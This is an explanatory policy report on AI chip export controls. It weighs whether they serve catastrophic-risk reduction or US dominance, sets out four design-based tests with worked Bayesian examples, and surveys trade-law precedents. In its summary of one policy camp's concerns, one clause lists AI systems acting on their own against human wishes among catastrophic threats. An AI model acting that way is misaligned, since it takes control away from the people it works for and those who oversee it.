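# How to tell whether AI chip controls serve safety or national dominance

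## AI chip controls and the dispute over their purpose

AI chip controls are government restrictions on who may buy or use the specialised processors that train and run advanced AI systems. The best-known controls date from October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of certain advanced chips to China. Two administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten them. Officials defend the controls on national security grounds. Some researchers defend them, or stricter versions that would be built into the chips, as protection against catastrophic harm from AI. Critics reply that talk of safety provides cover for one country's dominance over a technology that other countries also want.

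### Why chips

AI developers need three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model and send it across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on four properties. AI chips are detectable, because training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. They are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them. They are countable, so a government can set a limit and an inspector can check it. Finally, their supply is concentrated, with a small number of companies dominating chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines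 that print the finest circuits.

The small number of suppliers gives Washington unusual reach. Vipra points out in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that every leading AI chip depends on American technology at some stage of production. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with that technology. A factory in Taiwan that fills an order from a Chinese chip designer can therefore break American law even if the chips never enter the United States.

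Restricting chips is still an imprecise way to control AI. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that buyers who are cut off have strong reason to smuggle chips or build their own chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that AI has already outgrown hardware-centred policy. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals, though it grants that the controls do limit Chinese firms' compute. These problems would weaken a control whatever its purpose, so a control's poor performance is little evidence of what its makers intended.

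### Licences, and controls inside the chip

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to certain places or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules for chips. An exporter identifies a chip's category, then checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use means a licence is required. The rules sort destinations into country groups, and the one that matters most here is Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. There is also a blacklist of individual companies, called the Entity List.

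If the exporter needs a licence, BIS officials decide the application under a published review policy, which can matter as much as the requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips for China from the first policy to the second, which kept the licence requirement but changed the odds of getting a licence.

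To sort chips by speed, the rules use total processing performance, or TPP: the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The same unit can measure a building full of chips. A rule of November 2026 draws a line at 12 million TPP, according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which comes to 750 chips of that speed. Researchers who compare companies or countries often prefer a rougher unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses an amount of compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. (Nvidia is the American company whose designs are at the centre of most of these disputes.)

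A licence governs the sale of a chip, but after that the seller may have little idea where the chip goes or what it does there. A hardware-enabled mechanism would fill this gap with a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports or limits where or how someone uses it. The mildest versions only report the chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill that was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. Stronger versions, which Vipra describes, would let a third party monitor the kind and amount of work a chip does, or switch it off remotely. Sastry and colleagues also discuss physical limits on how many chips can work together, and "multiparty control", under which a risky training run could not start unless several parties agreed to it.

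### Two purposes

Two aims could motivate any of these measures. The safety purpose is to lower the chance of catastrophic harm from AI, regardless of who would cause it. The dominance purpose is to keep one state or its firms ahead of others in AI, regardless of how that affects the risk.

Safety and national dominance are easy to tell apart in hypothetical cases. Suppose a government bans its chipmakers from supplying foreign film studios because those studios compete with domestic ones. The ban helps a domestic industry but does not prevent any catastrophe that anyone has described. Now suppose the government caps the size of training runs at its own laboratories but not at foreign ones. It has given up part of its lead to slow work it considers dangerous.

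Most of the AI chip controls in force serve both safety and national dominance. For example, requiring a licence to export the fastest chips to China leaves fewer organisations able to train a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, but it also leaves American firms with weaker competitors. An official who cared only about safety and one who cared only about dominance could therefore support the same rule.

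### The critics

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, and the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin have argued together that an AI arms race between the United States and China has no winners and already has many losers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, develops that view into a history of the policy. In its account, people worried about AI alignment, or whether AI systems will act as their makers intend, popularised the idea of compute as a strategic choke point. They were first concerned about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. In 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse advanced AI or reach it first. By then many in Washington had adopted a separate doctrine of "choke point technologies", including Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and the Center for Security and Emerging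 Technology. The Center was a research centre with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the AI safety movement, and several of its former staff took posts in the White House and the Commerce Department. The Biden administration then introduced the chip controls of October 2022.

The essay's account of where chip controls came from is plausible, but its evidence is mixed. It traces them partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, yet a footnote quotes him saying nearly the opposite, that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through an algorithmic breakthrough than by holding most of the world's compute. A larger problem is that a policy's origins are weak evidence of its purpose. A security bureaucracy can turn an idea from safety research into a policy of rivalry, or into a safety policy written by people who worry most about one rival, and a record of who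 funded whom is consistent with both.

The essay's claim about targets is more useful because someone could check it. According to the essay, the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military, so the official justification doesn't fit the companies that the controls affect. The Pentagon disagrees about at least some Chinese buyers. It keeps a list of companies that it alleges have military backing, and CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that US officials had approved chip shipments to firms on that list. It is hard to see why officials approved the sales if the firms are a military danger, but if they are not, the military case for restricting them looks weak.

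Vipra's critique of controls built into chips is about American hegemony. Vipra writes that some researchers welcome the concentration of the chip market partly because it preserves American hegemony over advanced computation, and that few of them discuss what it would mean for one government to decide what the whole world may do with AI training. Vipra also expects "function creep", the spread of a power beyond its first use, because a state that can shut down a dangerous training run can also shut down an inconvenient one or a competitor's. Vipra considers industrial policy a legitimate goal but objects that American policy conflates it with national security.

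The Chinese government made a similar accusation in a dispute it opened at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. According to Vipra, it accused the United States of using export controls meant for global security and non-proliferation to serve commercial technological leadership, and it has elsewhere called the controls "unilateral bullying". Any government that lost access to chips would protest, whatever the reason, so these complaints are weak evidence of the controls' purpose. Antony Blinken's reply as US Secretary of State, that the controls were not meant to impede China's progress, is similarly weak evidence.

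### The defenders, and the officials

Defenders of the controls consider AI dangerous and want fewer actors to have it. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) used dozens of interviews to map the American debate and found a camp that favours a "strategy of control", which would limit the most advanced chips and models to a small group of allies. This camp worries about catastrophic threats, including AI systems that act on their own against human wishes, AI-assisted weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Its non-proliferation argument is that each new country with a frontier programme adds a place where something could go wrong. It also argues that two rivals racing to develop AI already have reasons to skimp on testing, and that with three or four in the race, each would have even less room for caution.

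The same camp also includes people for whom staying ahead is reason enough to support controls. Winter-Levy places them in a long line of national security hawks. A third group, between them and the non-proliferation group, makes the lead-as-safety argument, which holds that one state's lead is itself a way to prevent catastrophe because that state would use it carefully. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure an advantage in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats this change as a reversal. Amodei could reply that the danger is the same and only his view of the remedy has changed.

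Officials have often stated the purpose of the controls more plainly than theorists have. The mission statement of BIS (2026) includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" alongside national security, foreign policy and economic objectives. When the agency allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS press release that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

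Kessler's remark suggests that a state can pursue dominance by selling chips as well as by withholding them, which the hegemony critique tends to overlook. Winter-Levy describes a second camp, in favour of "diffusion", which wants American technology entrenched abroad before Chinese suppliers arrive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an adviser to Donald Trump, called for spreading American open-source models "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance". A commentary from the think tank Brookings criticises the effort to keep China "in a technological box" on the grounds that it could weaken American companies' advantage in world markets. Looser rules therefore do not show that a state has stopped seeking dominance, and people who oppose controls may want it as much as those who draft them.

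### What turns on the answer

A rule adopted for selfish reasons can still lower the risk of catastrophe. The motive matters partly because chip controls need other people's cooperation, and those people form a view of what the controls are for.

Proponents of hardware-enabled mechanisms hope that the United States and China could use them to monitor each other's large training runs and so verify an agreement on AI. Vipra doubts that this can work while one side makes the chips. China could not confirm that the United States had kept no unmonitored chips and left no back door in the rest. It might accept some uncertainty if it believed the United States wanted mutual restraint, but it would have no reason to if it believed the United States wanted to win. *A Costly Illusion of Control* even claims that US policy has blocked any international safety regime. That is a strong claim, given that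 the same essay describes Chinese safety researchers taking part in a 2025 meeting in Singapore. Its narrower complaint, that US blacklists make it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences, is easier to accept.

Chips reach China through third countries, and Chatham House names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. Washington can threaten to impose licence requirements on such countries, as it did with both in November 2026, but policing resellers takes local effort, and a government will put less effort into protecting another country's market share than into guarding against a shared danger. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Japan and the Netherlands joined the American controls unwillingly and still resist parts of them. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of diffusion fear the United Arab Emirates and India, both tentatively involved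 in joint work on AI safety, would abandon that work if Washington restricted their access to chips.

Safety researchers face the question of whether a chip control serves safety or national dominance whenever someone asks them to endorse one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says its nineteen authors disagree about which of the mechanisms it describes would be desirable, if any, and warns that design details could decide whether a policy helps or harms. Each restriction also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, as both Vipra and the supporters of diffusion argue, and a China with its own advanced chips would be outside the reach of any later control, including one that safety researchers badly wanted. If the choke point works for only a limited number of years, a government that uses those years to pursue commercial advantage uses up leverage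 that safety policy may need.

### Main US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of certain advanced AI chips to China, citing national security, which Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) treats as the start of the chip war.
- October 2023: BIS adds technologies to its control lists and changes the performance thresholds for chips.
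- December 2024: BIS puts many more Chinese semiconductor companies on the Entity List and controls more chipmaking tools.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI models.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halts exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the earlier limits.
- 13 May 2025: BIS begins to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before it was due to take effect, as the law firm Baker McKenzie recorded.
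- July 2025: The administration lets H20 sales resume, a reversal that Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes as quiet.
- August 2025: Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the US government a share of their revenue from China, a deal that, for Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, redefined export control policy.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to "approved customers in China", as Malay Mail (2025) reported, with a 25 per cent fee for the government.
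- 15 January 2026: BIS puts the December announcement into a rule, which by JD Supra's account covers chips with a TPP below 21,000.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A new BIS rule extends licensing to data centres that give companies from arms-embargoed countries large amounts of compute remotely, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

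## How to infer purpose from the design of a rule

The pursuit of safety and the pursuit of dominance can both lead to the same chip control, so the details of a rule are better evidence of its purpose than its existence. Officials with different aims would probably disagree about whom to exempt, who should decide on licences, and what a restricted country could do to have the restrictions lifted. These choices range from strong evidence of purpose to almost no evidence at all.

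### Motive, stated reason and design

People use "the purpose of a rule" to mean the motive of the officials who wrote it, the reason the government gave in public, or the aim that would most naturally lead someone to choose its targets, exemptions and exit conditions. These can differ for the same rule. An official may want a promotion, the government may cite weapons of mass destruction in the preamble, and the rule may mostly affect companies that make consumer software.

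The four tests in this method focus on a rule's design because people can read a published rule but can't observe officials' motives directly. A rule also usually has many authors who want different things, so there may be no single motive to find.

The WTO's Appellate Body took a similar position in 1996, when it ruled on Japan's liquor taxes. Japan taxed shochu, a spirit produced domestically, more lightly than competing spirits such as whisky and rum. The judges examined "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the tax instead of sorting through the legislators' many reasons, and added that the size of the tax gap could itself be evidence. However, they were asking only whether the tax protected Japanese producers, and they held that it didn't matter whether anyone had intended this.

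In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred the purpose of a city's ordinances from their design. Hialeah, Florida, had banned animal sacrifice soon after a church of the Santeria religion, which practises it, announced plans to open there. The city cited public health and cruelty to animals. The justices noted that it had left almost every other kind of killing alone, including slaughter for food, pest control and the euthanasia of unwanted animals. They also found that milder rules, such as rules on the disposal of carcasses, would have served the stated aims without a total ban. They concluded that the object of the ordinances was to suppress the religion's central practice.

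Chip controls can have both faults. A control covers too little if it ignores domestic training runs that are as dangerous as the foreign ones it blocks, and too much if it blocks foreign uses that nobody considers dangerous. However, the court's standard of proof doesn't apply here. American judges are deeply suspicious of any law that singles out a religion, while most people expect a government to treat a foreign rival differently from its own companies.

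Speeches can still help, but governments have reason to describe their aims in the most acceptable terms. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives the example of Nazi Germany, which assured the Allies in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. A statement is more informative if it is awkward for the speaker's own side. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, declared that "Winning the AI race = market share" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, 2025). The remark doesn't help a government that defends its chip rules abroad as security measures, so Krishnan probably meant it. But he is only one adviser, and domestic chipmakers would have liked the remark.

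Leaked deliberations may be better evidence because the speakers did not expect an audience. They would be most useful for showing which options officials rejected. If officials turned down a draft that would have reduced the risk just as much while doing less damage to foreign competitors, that would be strong evidence that the rule was meant to serve national dominance, and the final text would not reveal it. Leaks are selective, however, because the leaker chooses which documents to release.

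### Features that a dominance-seeking state would find expensive

Scholars of international relations have long studied a closely related problem, which is how a peaceful state can reassure its rivals when an aggressive state would offer the same assurances. The usual solution is a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such signals can reassure. His central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

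A feature of a chip control tells us about a state's purpose only if a state that seeks dominance while talking about safety would have to give up a lot to adopt it. An honest state might give up nothing, as Yoder points out, because it never meant to break its promise. A ban on selling chips to terrorist groups fails this test, since every government would be happy with it. A cap on the size of training runs in the state's own laboratories passes, because it would hold back a state that seeks dominance.

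The condition also rules out lost revenue as proof that export controls are sincerely meant for safety. The controls can cost a country's chipmakers a great deal of revenue, but a state that wanted to stay ahead would willingly give up some revenue to hold a rival back.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology), applied the idea of costly signals to AI and included two further kinds. A state bears instalment costs over time, and the brief's examples include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. It bears reducible costs up front but can recover them later, depending on how it behaves. Of the brief's examples, chip accounting seems the most useful for judging chip controls, because a state that planned to race ahead in secret would have the most to hide. This holds only if the state applies the accounting to its own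 data centres and lets outsiders see the results.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that sunk costs can reassure rivals when the prize is large enough. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through AI, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any rival, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A restrained United States would accept a large sunk cost to reassure them, but an aggressive one would accept at least as large a cost, because it has more to gain from reaching the advantage in peace. In their formal model, the rivals therefore learn nothing about American intentions from a sunk cost.

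Tying hands works differently in the model. An aggressive state keeps its promise not to exploit its advantage if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. A restrained state keeps its promise too, so rivals still can't tell which kind of state they face, but they are safe either way.

This result is perhaps the best reason to judge a rule by its design rather than its makers' motives. A rule that binds its makers can protect other countries even if the makers would prefer to be free of it. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. If AI could give one state lasting dominance, V would be enormous, and Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could match it.

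There are other reasons for caution about costly signals:

- Intentions change. New officials take over, and the same officials may want more once dominance is within reach. A verdict on a rule from 2023 is weak evidence about the government of 2026.
- Honest states may refuse to send the signal. Yoder argues that most reassuring gestures, such as cutting one's own forces, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to others. Similarly, a government that sincerely feared an AI catastrophe might decline to cap its own laboratories because it feared a less careful rival would overtake them.
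- Most of this is theory. Yoder and Haynes, in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, turned to laboratory experiments because there was so little empirical work on how states reassure each other.
- Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, observe that the standard models tend to assume that costly signals speak for themselves. An American and a Chinese analyst could easily draw different conclusions from the same self-imposed cap.

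### Putting numbers on a feature

Analysts who disagree about a feature can at least write down how likely they think it is under each purpose. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which it should change their minds. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of dominance after seeing the feature = odds before × (probability of the feature under dominance ÷ probability of the feature under safety)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours dominance, a ratio below 1 favours safety, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

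The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with 1 to 1 odds that a chip control serves dominance rather than safety, then learns that it exempts the state's own developers. The analyst thinks that a state seeking dominance would include this exemption with probability 0.9 and a state seeking safety with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so the odds become 1.8 to 1, and the probability of dominance rises from 50 to about 64 per cent. The exemption is meaningful evidence of dominance, but an analyst who treated it as proof would be badly overconfident.

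If the control had restricted the state's own developers, the same assumptions would give that choice a probability of 0.1 for a state seeking dominance and 0.5 for one seeking safety. The odds would then be 5 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of about 83 per cent. The presence of a feature that burdens the state itself is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence, as one would expect if honest states sometimes leave such features out.

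Suppose the analyst then learns that the control with the exemption also leaves every decision to one government, with no outside body able to review it. Taken alone, this second feature has a probability of 0.8 if the control serves dominance and 0.4 if it serves safety, a ratio of 2. The analyst can multiply the earlier odds by 2 only if that ratio also holds among controls with the exemption. If it does, the odds of dominance rise to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78 per cent.

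This would be right only if the two features were independent given the purpose, and they almost certainly aren't. Rules made under export law tend to have both, because export law mainly concerns what leaves the country and a national agency administers it. The analyst should ask how likely the second feature is among rules that already have the first. If the answer is 0.85 under dominance and 0.7 under safety, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the odds come to 2.2 to 1 in favour of dominance, a probability of 69 per cent.

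The error grows with the number of tests. Multiplying the ratios for four features, each 1.8, as if they were independent would give odds of about 10.5 to 1, or 91 per cent. But if all four features followed automatically from a single decision to use export law, the analyst would have only one piece of evidence, and the probability should still be 64 per cent.

There have been too few chip controls to supply real frequencies for these formulas, so each test gives one of three verdicts instead of a number. A feature *points to safety* if a state seeking dominance would give up a lot by adopting it and a state seeking safety would have good reason to adopt it. It *points to dominance* if it helps the state stay ahead and a state seeking safety would probably have chosen an alternative that didn't require giving up too much. It is *uninformative* if both states would be about equally likely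 to adopt it, and this verdict should be common.

### The lead-as-safety argument

A purpose can also be hard to classify because some people want a lead for the sake of safety. They believe somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any one country holds back, so how carefully it is built depends on who is in front and how closely the others follow. A laboratory whose closest competitor is two years behind can spend three extra months on testing and stay ahead, which it couldn't do if the competitor were one month behind. On this view, withholding chips from a rival gives the leader more time for safety without requiring it to go any faster.

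Supporters also have reasons to want the United States in particular to hold this reserve. Winter-Levy noted in 2024 that American organisations had led the world in publishing fairly detailed voluntary frameworks for managing AI risks. He added that American companies and regulators could, in theory, use their control over most of the world's compute to address safety as the technology advanced. If the United States helped other countries reach the frontier, it would have less influence over how carefully anyone proceeded.

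Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, which it equates with one to two years of progress. It estimates that the main safety bills under discussion, which would require companies to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities, would add perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. American developers could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, whereas large sales of advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about two to one. These estimates are rough, as the author says, but they would have to be very wrong to change the comparison. On this view, someone who cares about safety should be strict about chip exports and relaxed about the cost of rules at home.

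One reply is that the controls make the race worse, because governments that feel threatened by American AI may develop their own more recklessly to keep pace, a danger Patell and Guest mention. A supporter can answer that a rival without chips may want to hurry but won't be able to. The strength of this answer depends on how tight the controls are. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but he thought China could still gather enough in one place to match the largest American training runs. In that case the controls would have given China a reason to rush without taking away its means, at least for a few years. Harithas expects the shortage to hurt much more by 2030, if training a frontier model then takes millions of chips.

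Another reply is that nothing holds the leader to its good intentions. The argument depends on the leader being careful today and staying careful when it has far more power and fewer rivals able to object. Supporters can fairly say that somebody will lead in any case, and that they would rather it were a democracy. That is a reason to prefer one leader to another, but it doesn't justify leaving that leader without any outside check.

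The most damaging reply is that a lead prevents no harm until someone gives up part of it to be more cautious. Winter-Levy describes a mixed record up to the end of 2024. The companies' safety frameworks were voluntary, the governor of California had vetoed a pioneering AI safety bill, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. If caution would reduce the lead by only a percent or two, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a government that wants the lead for safety has little reason to reject caution.

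For anyone trying to infer purpose, the trouble is that lead-as-safety and dominance predict many of the same rules. Both predict restrictions aimed at the rival, exemptions for domestic developers, and decisions kept in the leader's own hands. The earlier example shows what follows from this. Suppose half of the safety-minded governments believe in lead-as-safety and would exempt their own developers with probability 0.9, while the other half would do so with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, the figure used above. After the analyst sees the exemption, the probabilities are:

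| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 50% | 64% |
| Safety through a lead | 25% | 32% |
| Safety without a lead | 25% | 4% |

The exemption nearly rules out safety without a lead, but dominance is still exactly twice as likely as safety through a lead, as it was at the start. A verdict of "points to dominance" should therefore be "points to dominance or to safety through a lead" until other evidence separates the two.

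The best evidence of which purpose a government has would be a commitment to use its lead to slow development. A government could legislate, for example, that once its laboratories are a year ahead, any larger training run must wait for outside testing. This would only bind a government that wanted the lead for safety to do what it already intended, but a government that wanted dominance would have to give up the advantage it was seeking. Harithas describes strategic planners who think that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will found a "hundred-year dynasty", and planners who believe that would have no reason to make such a commitment.

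A promise to slow down later is easy to make, so it would have to be hard to escape. Patell and Guest discuss automatic penalties and find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the UN resolution that endorsed it, a participant could report a serious breach, and sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A slowdown rule could similarly take effect by default unless a body outside the leading government agreed to waive it.

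A government's willingness to sell advanced chips to China also helps to distinguish safety from dominance as its purpose. A government that thought safety depended on keeping its lead in AI would be very reluctant to sell them, whereas one that understood dominance as market share, as Krishnan does, might be eager to.

### Explanations that involve neither purpose

Some features of chip rules come from company lobbying and have little to do with safety or dominance. Winter-Levy notes that American firms have always pushed to keep their foreign customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nvidia constantly lobbies for permission to sell its advanced chips to China. AI Frontiers argues that such sales strengthen the Chinese developers who compete with American ones, and reports that 100 of 103 Chinese models in 2024 were trained on American hardware. If that is right, a rule that permits the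 sales may reduce safety and erode the American lead in AI models, so a chipmaker's influence explains the rule better than either purpose does.

Bayes' rule gives a misleading answer if the analyst leaves out an explanation other than safety or dominance, such as lobbying. Suppose a loophole has probability 0.02 under dominance, 0.01 under safety and 0.5 under successful lobbying. An analyst who compares only the two purposes gets a ratio of 2 in favour of dominance. But if lobbying starts at a probability of just 10 per cent, and the rest is split evenly between the two purposes, the loophole raises the probability of lobbying to about 79 per cent. It is therefore sensible to look for a third explanation when a feature would be surprising under both purposes.

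A rule's design may also reflect legal convenience. Officials in a hurry use the powers they already have, and an agency with authority over exports will write an export rule even if its staff are just as worried about laboratories at home. One check is whether the government asked the legislature for the missing power, and how hard it tried. Underfunding can also make a government look insincere. Astral Codex Ten puts BIS's budget for policing chips at about $50 million a year, which experts consider too little to stop the smuggling. Poor enforcement by an agency of that size is weak evidence of what the officials who wrote the rule wanted, though a legislature that keeps the budget small year after year does show something of its own priorities.

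### The four tests

Each test asks about a feature that a state seeking dominance would usually find expensive:

1. Does the state restrict its own developers when they do the same dangerous work?
2. Who decides and enforces, and can anyone outside the state check or overrule them?
3. Does the control come into force because of something tied to catastrophic risk, or because of who the buyer is?
4. Can a restricted state gain access by accepting safety commitments?

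The reasoning about costly features comes from Fearon and Kydd, and both CSET and Patell and Guest had already applied it to AI. The tests of self-restriction and of triggers resemble the U.S. Supreme Court's comparison between what Hialeah banned and what it allowed. The question of who decides draws mostly on Vipra's critique of American control over chips and on the multiparty controls that Sastry and colleagues discuss. The test of exchange resembles what Winter-Levy calls a "strategy of leverage", whose supporters would use access to American AI to win concessions, including on safety standards. The choice of these four tests, the three verdicts and the worked numbers are this report's own, and rest only on the arguments given for them.

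## First test: does the state restrict its own developers?

An AI model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software is dangerous wherever someone trains it. If a government blocks foreign developers from building such a model because it fears the consequences, it should also want some limit on domestic developers who build one. A government that only wants to stay ahead has no such reason to limit them, and doing so could shrink its lead. The test is to ask what a state requires of a domestic company that does what its chip controls prevent abroad.

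Domestic rules can differ from the controls on foreign developers. A government can inspect laboratories, demand documents and prosecute managers on its own territory but not in a rival country, so it might reasonably deny chips to foreign laboratories and settle for inspections at home. If the purpose is safety, however, the domestic rules should offer comparable protection, meaning that they could stop a company from doing something dangerous.

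### Five levels of domestic restriction

| Domestic policy | What it requires of a domestic developer | What a state seeking dominance would give up |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | Nothing |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though the developer may let officials test a model | Very little, since the developer can refuse |
| Reporting | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | A little money and some secrecy |
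| Binding safety standards | Meet a standard or stop | Possibly months of progress |
| Same limit for all | Stay under the limit that applies to foreigners | Much of the lead itself |

Binding standards are much stronger evidence of a safety purpose than reporting requirements, because a reporting law lets a company do almost anything as long as it reports it. Some academic treaty proposals would go further and set the same limit for everyone.

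The lead-as-safety argument and the dominance purpose also imply different policies in the middle of the table. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety would reject an equal cap, which gives the lead away, but should welcome reporting duties and probably binding standards, which would use up little of it. It is hard to explain on safety grounds why a government that warns of catastrophe and has a comfortable lead would still refuse even a reporting law.

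Some domestic rules should not count as evidence that a state's chip controls serve safety. A duty to protect models from theft restricts developers, but a state seeking dominance would want it anyway, since theft helps rivals. Rules against political dissent or addictive chatbots may be strict and still do nothing about catastrophic risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. This is a real check on developers, and it undermines the claim that China doesn't regulate them. But an assessment that mostly screens for forbidden content would be poor evidence that a Chinese export control was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

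### The precedent in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty at the core of WTO law, contains a close precedent for this test. GATT generally forbids governments to ban or cap exports, but Article XX(g) lets a government restrict trade to conserve an exhaustible natural resource if the restriction takes effect "in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption". A country that stops exporting a scarce metal but lets its own factories use as much as they like is reserving the metal for its own industry rather than conserving it.

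In *US–Gasoline* (1996), Venezuela and Brazil challenged an American clean-air rule on the composition of gasoline. American refiners could generally measure their progress against the quality of their own gasoline in 1990, while most foreign refiners had to meet an average set by statute. The WTO's Appellate Body read Article XX(g) as requiring "even-handedness" but not identical treatment, and found that the United States met this requirement because American refiners faced limits too. It added that a measure placing every limit on imports and none on domestic goods would be "naked discrimination".

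The United States lost anyway, under the opening paragraph of Article XX, which forbids unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. American regulators had considered what the statutory figure would cost domestic refiners but not foreign ones. They had also not tried hard enough to work with Venezuela and Brazil on verifying foreign refiners' data. So a state can restrict its own companies and still design the details to favour them.

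*China–Rare Earths* (2014) concerned exports, so it is closer to chip controls. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China replied that the quotas conserved the minerals and that it also limited extraction and production at home. The panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy instead. On appeal, the Appellate Body held that domestic limits must be real, not just on paper, and must reinforce the limits on trade. It did not require China to show that the burden fell evenly on foreign and domestic users, but it found it hard to imagine that a measure far harsher on foreigners could qualify.

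The reasoning in both rulings applies fairly well to chip controls. The gasoline case supports looking for comparable limits instead of identical ones, and the rare earths case is a reason not to give credit for a domestic cap that nobody reaches.

As law, they apply poorly to chip controls. Chips are not a natural resource, and the exception in Article XX for measures that protect human life or health has no clause about domestic restrictions. More importantly, governments defend chip controls as security measures. Article XXI allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations, and sets no condition on what the state does at home. The United States has long maintained that WTO panels may not second-guess such a claim. Panels have disagreed since 2019,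 when one ruled on Russia's restrictions on transit from Ukraine, but that panel required only a genuine emergency and a minimally plausible connection between the measure and the security interest. The Appellate Body has also lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. A state can therefore avoid the legal test by calling its controls security measures, but an analyst still has reason to ask whether it restricts its own developers.

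### Why the chip rule alone is the wrong thing to test

American export law covers only what leaves the country or reaches foreign persons, so BIS could not use it to cap a training run in Texas by an American company with American staff. A chip rule is therefore about equally likely to omit domestic developers whether it serves safety or national dominance. An exclusion is better evidence when the statute let officials choose whether to include it, and the November 2026 rule's exclusion for US-headquartered companies may be an example.

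The test must cover the state's whole policy, including its statutes, executive orders and informal pressure on companies. It must also distinguish a government that has not acted from one that has removed limits. Officials may impose no duty on domestic developers because they lack the legal power, but that cannot explain why they would repeal an existing duty or try to stop someone else from imposing one.

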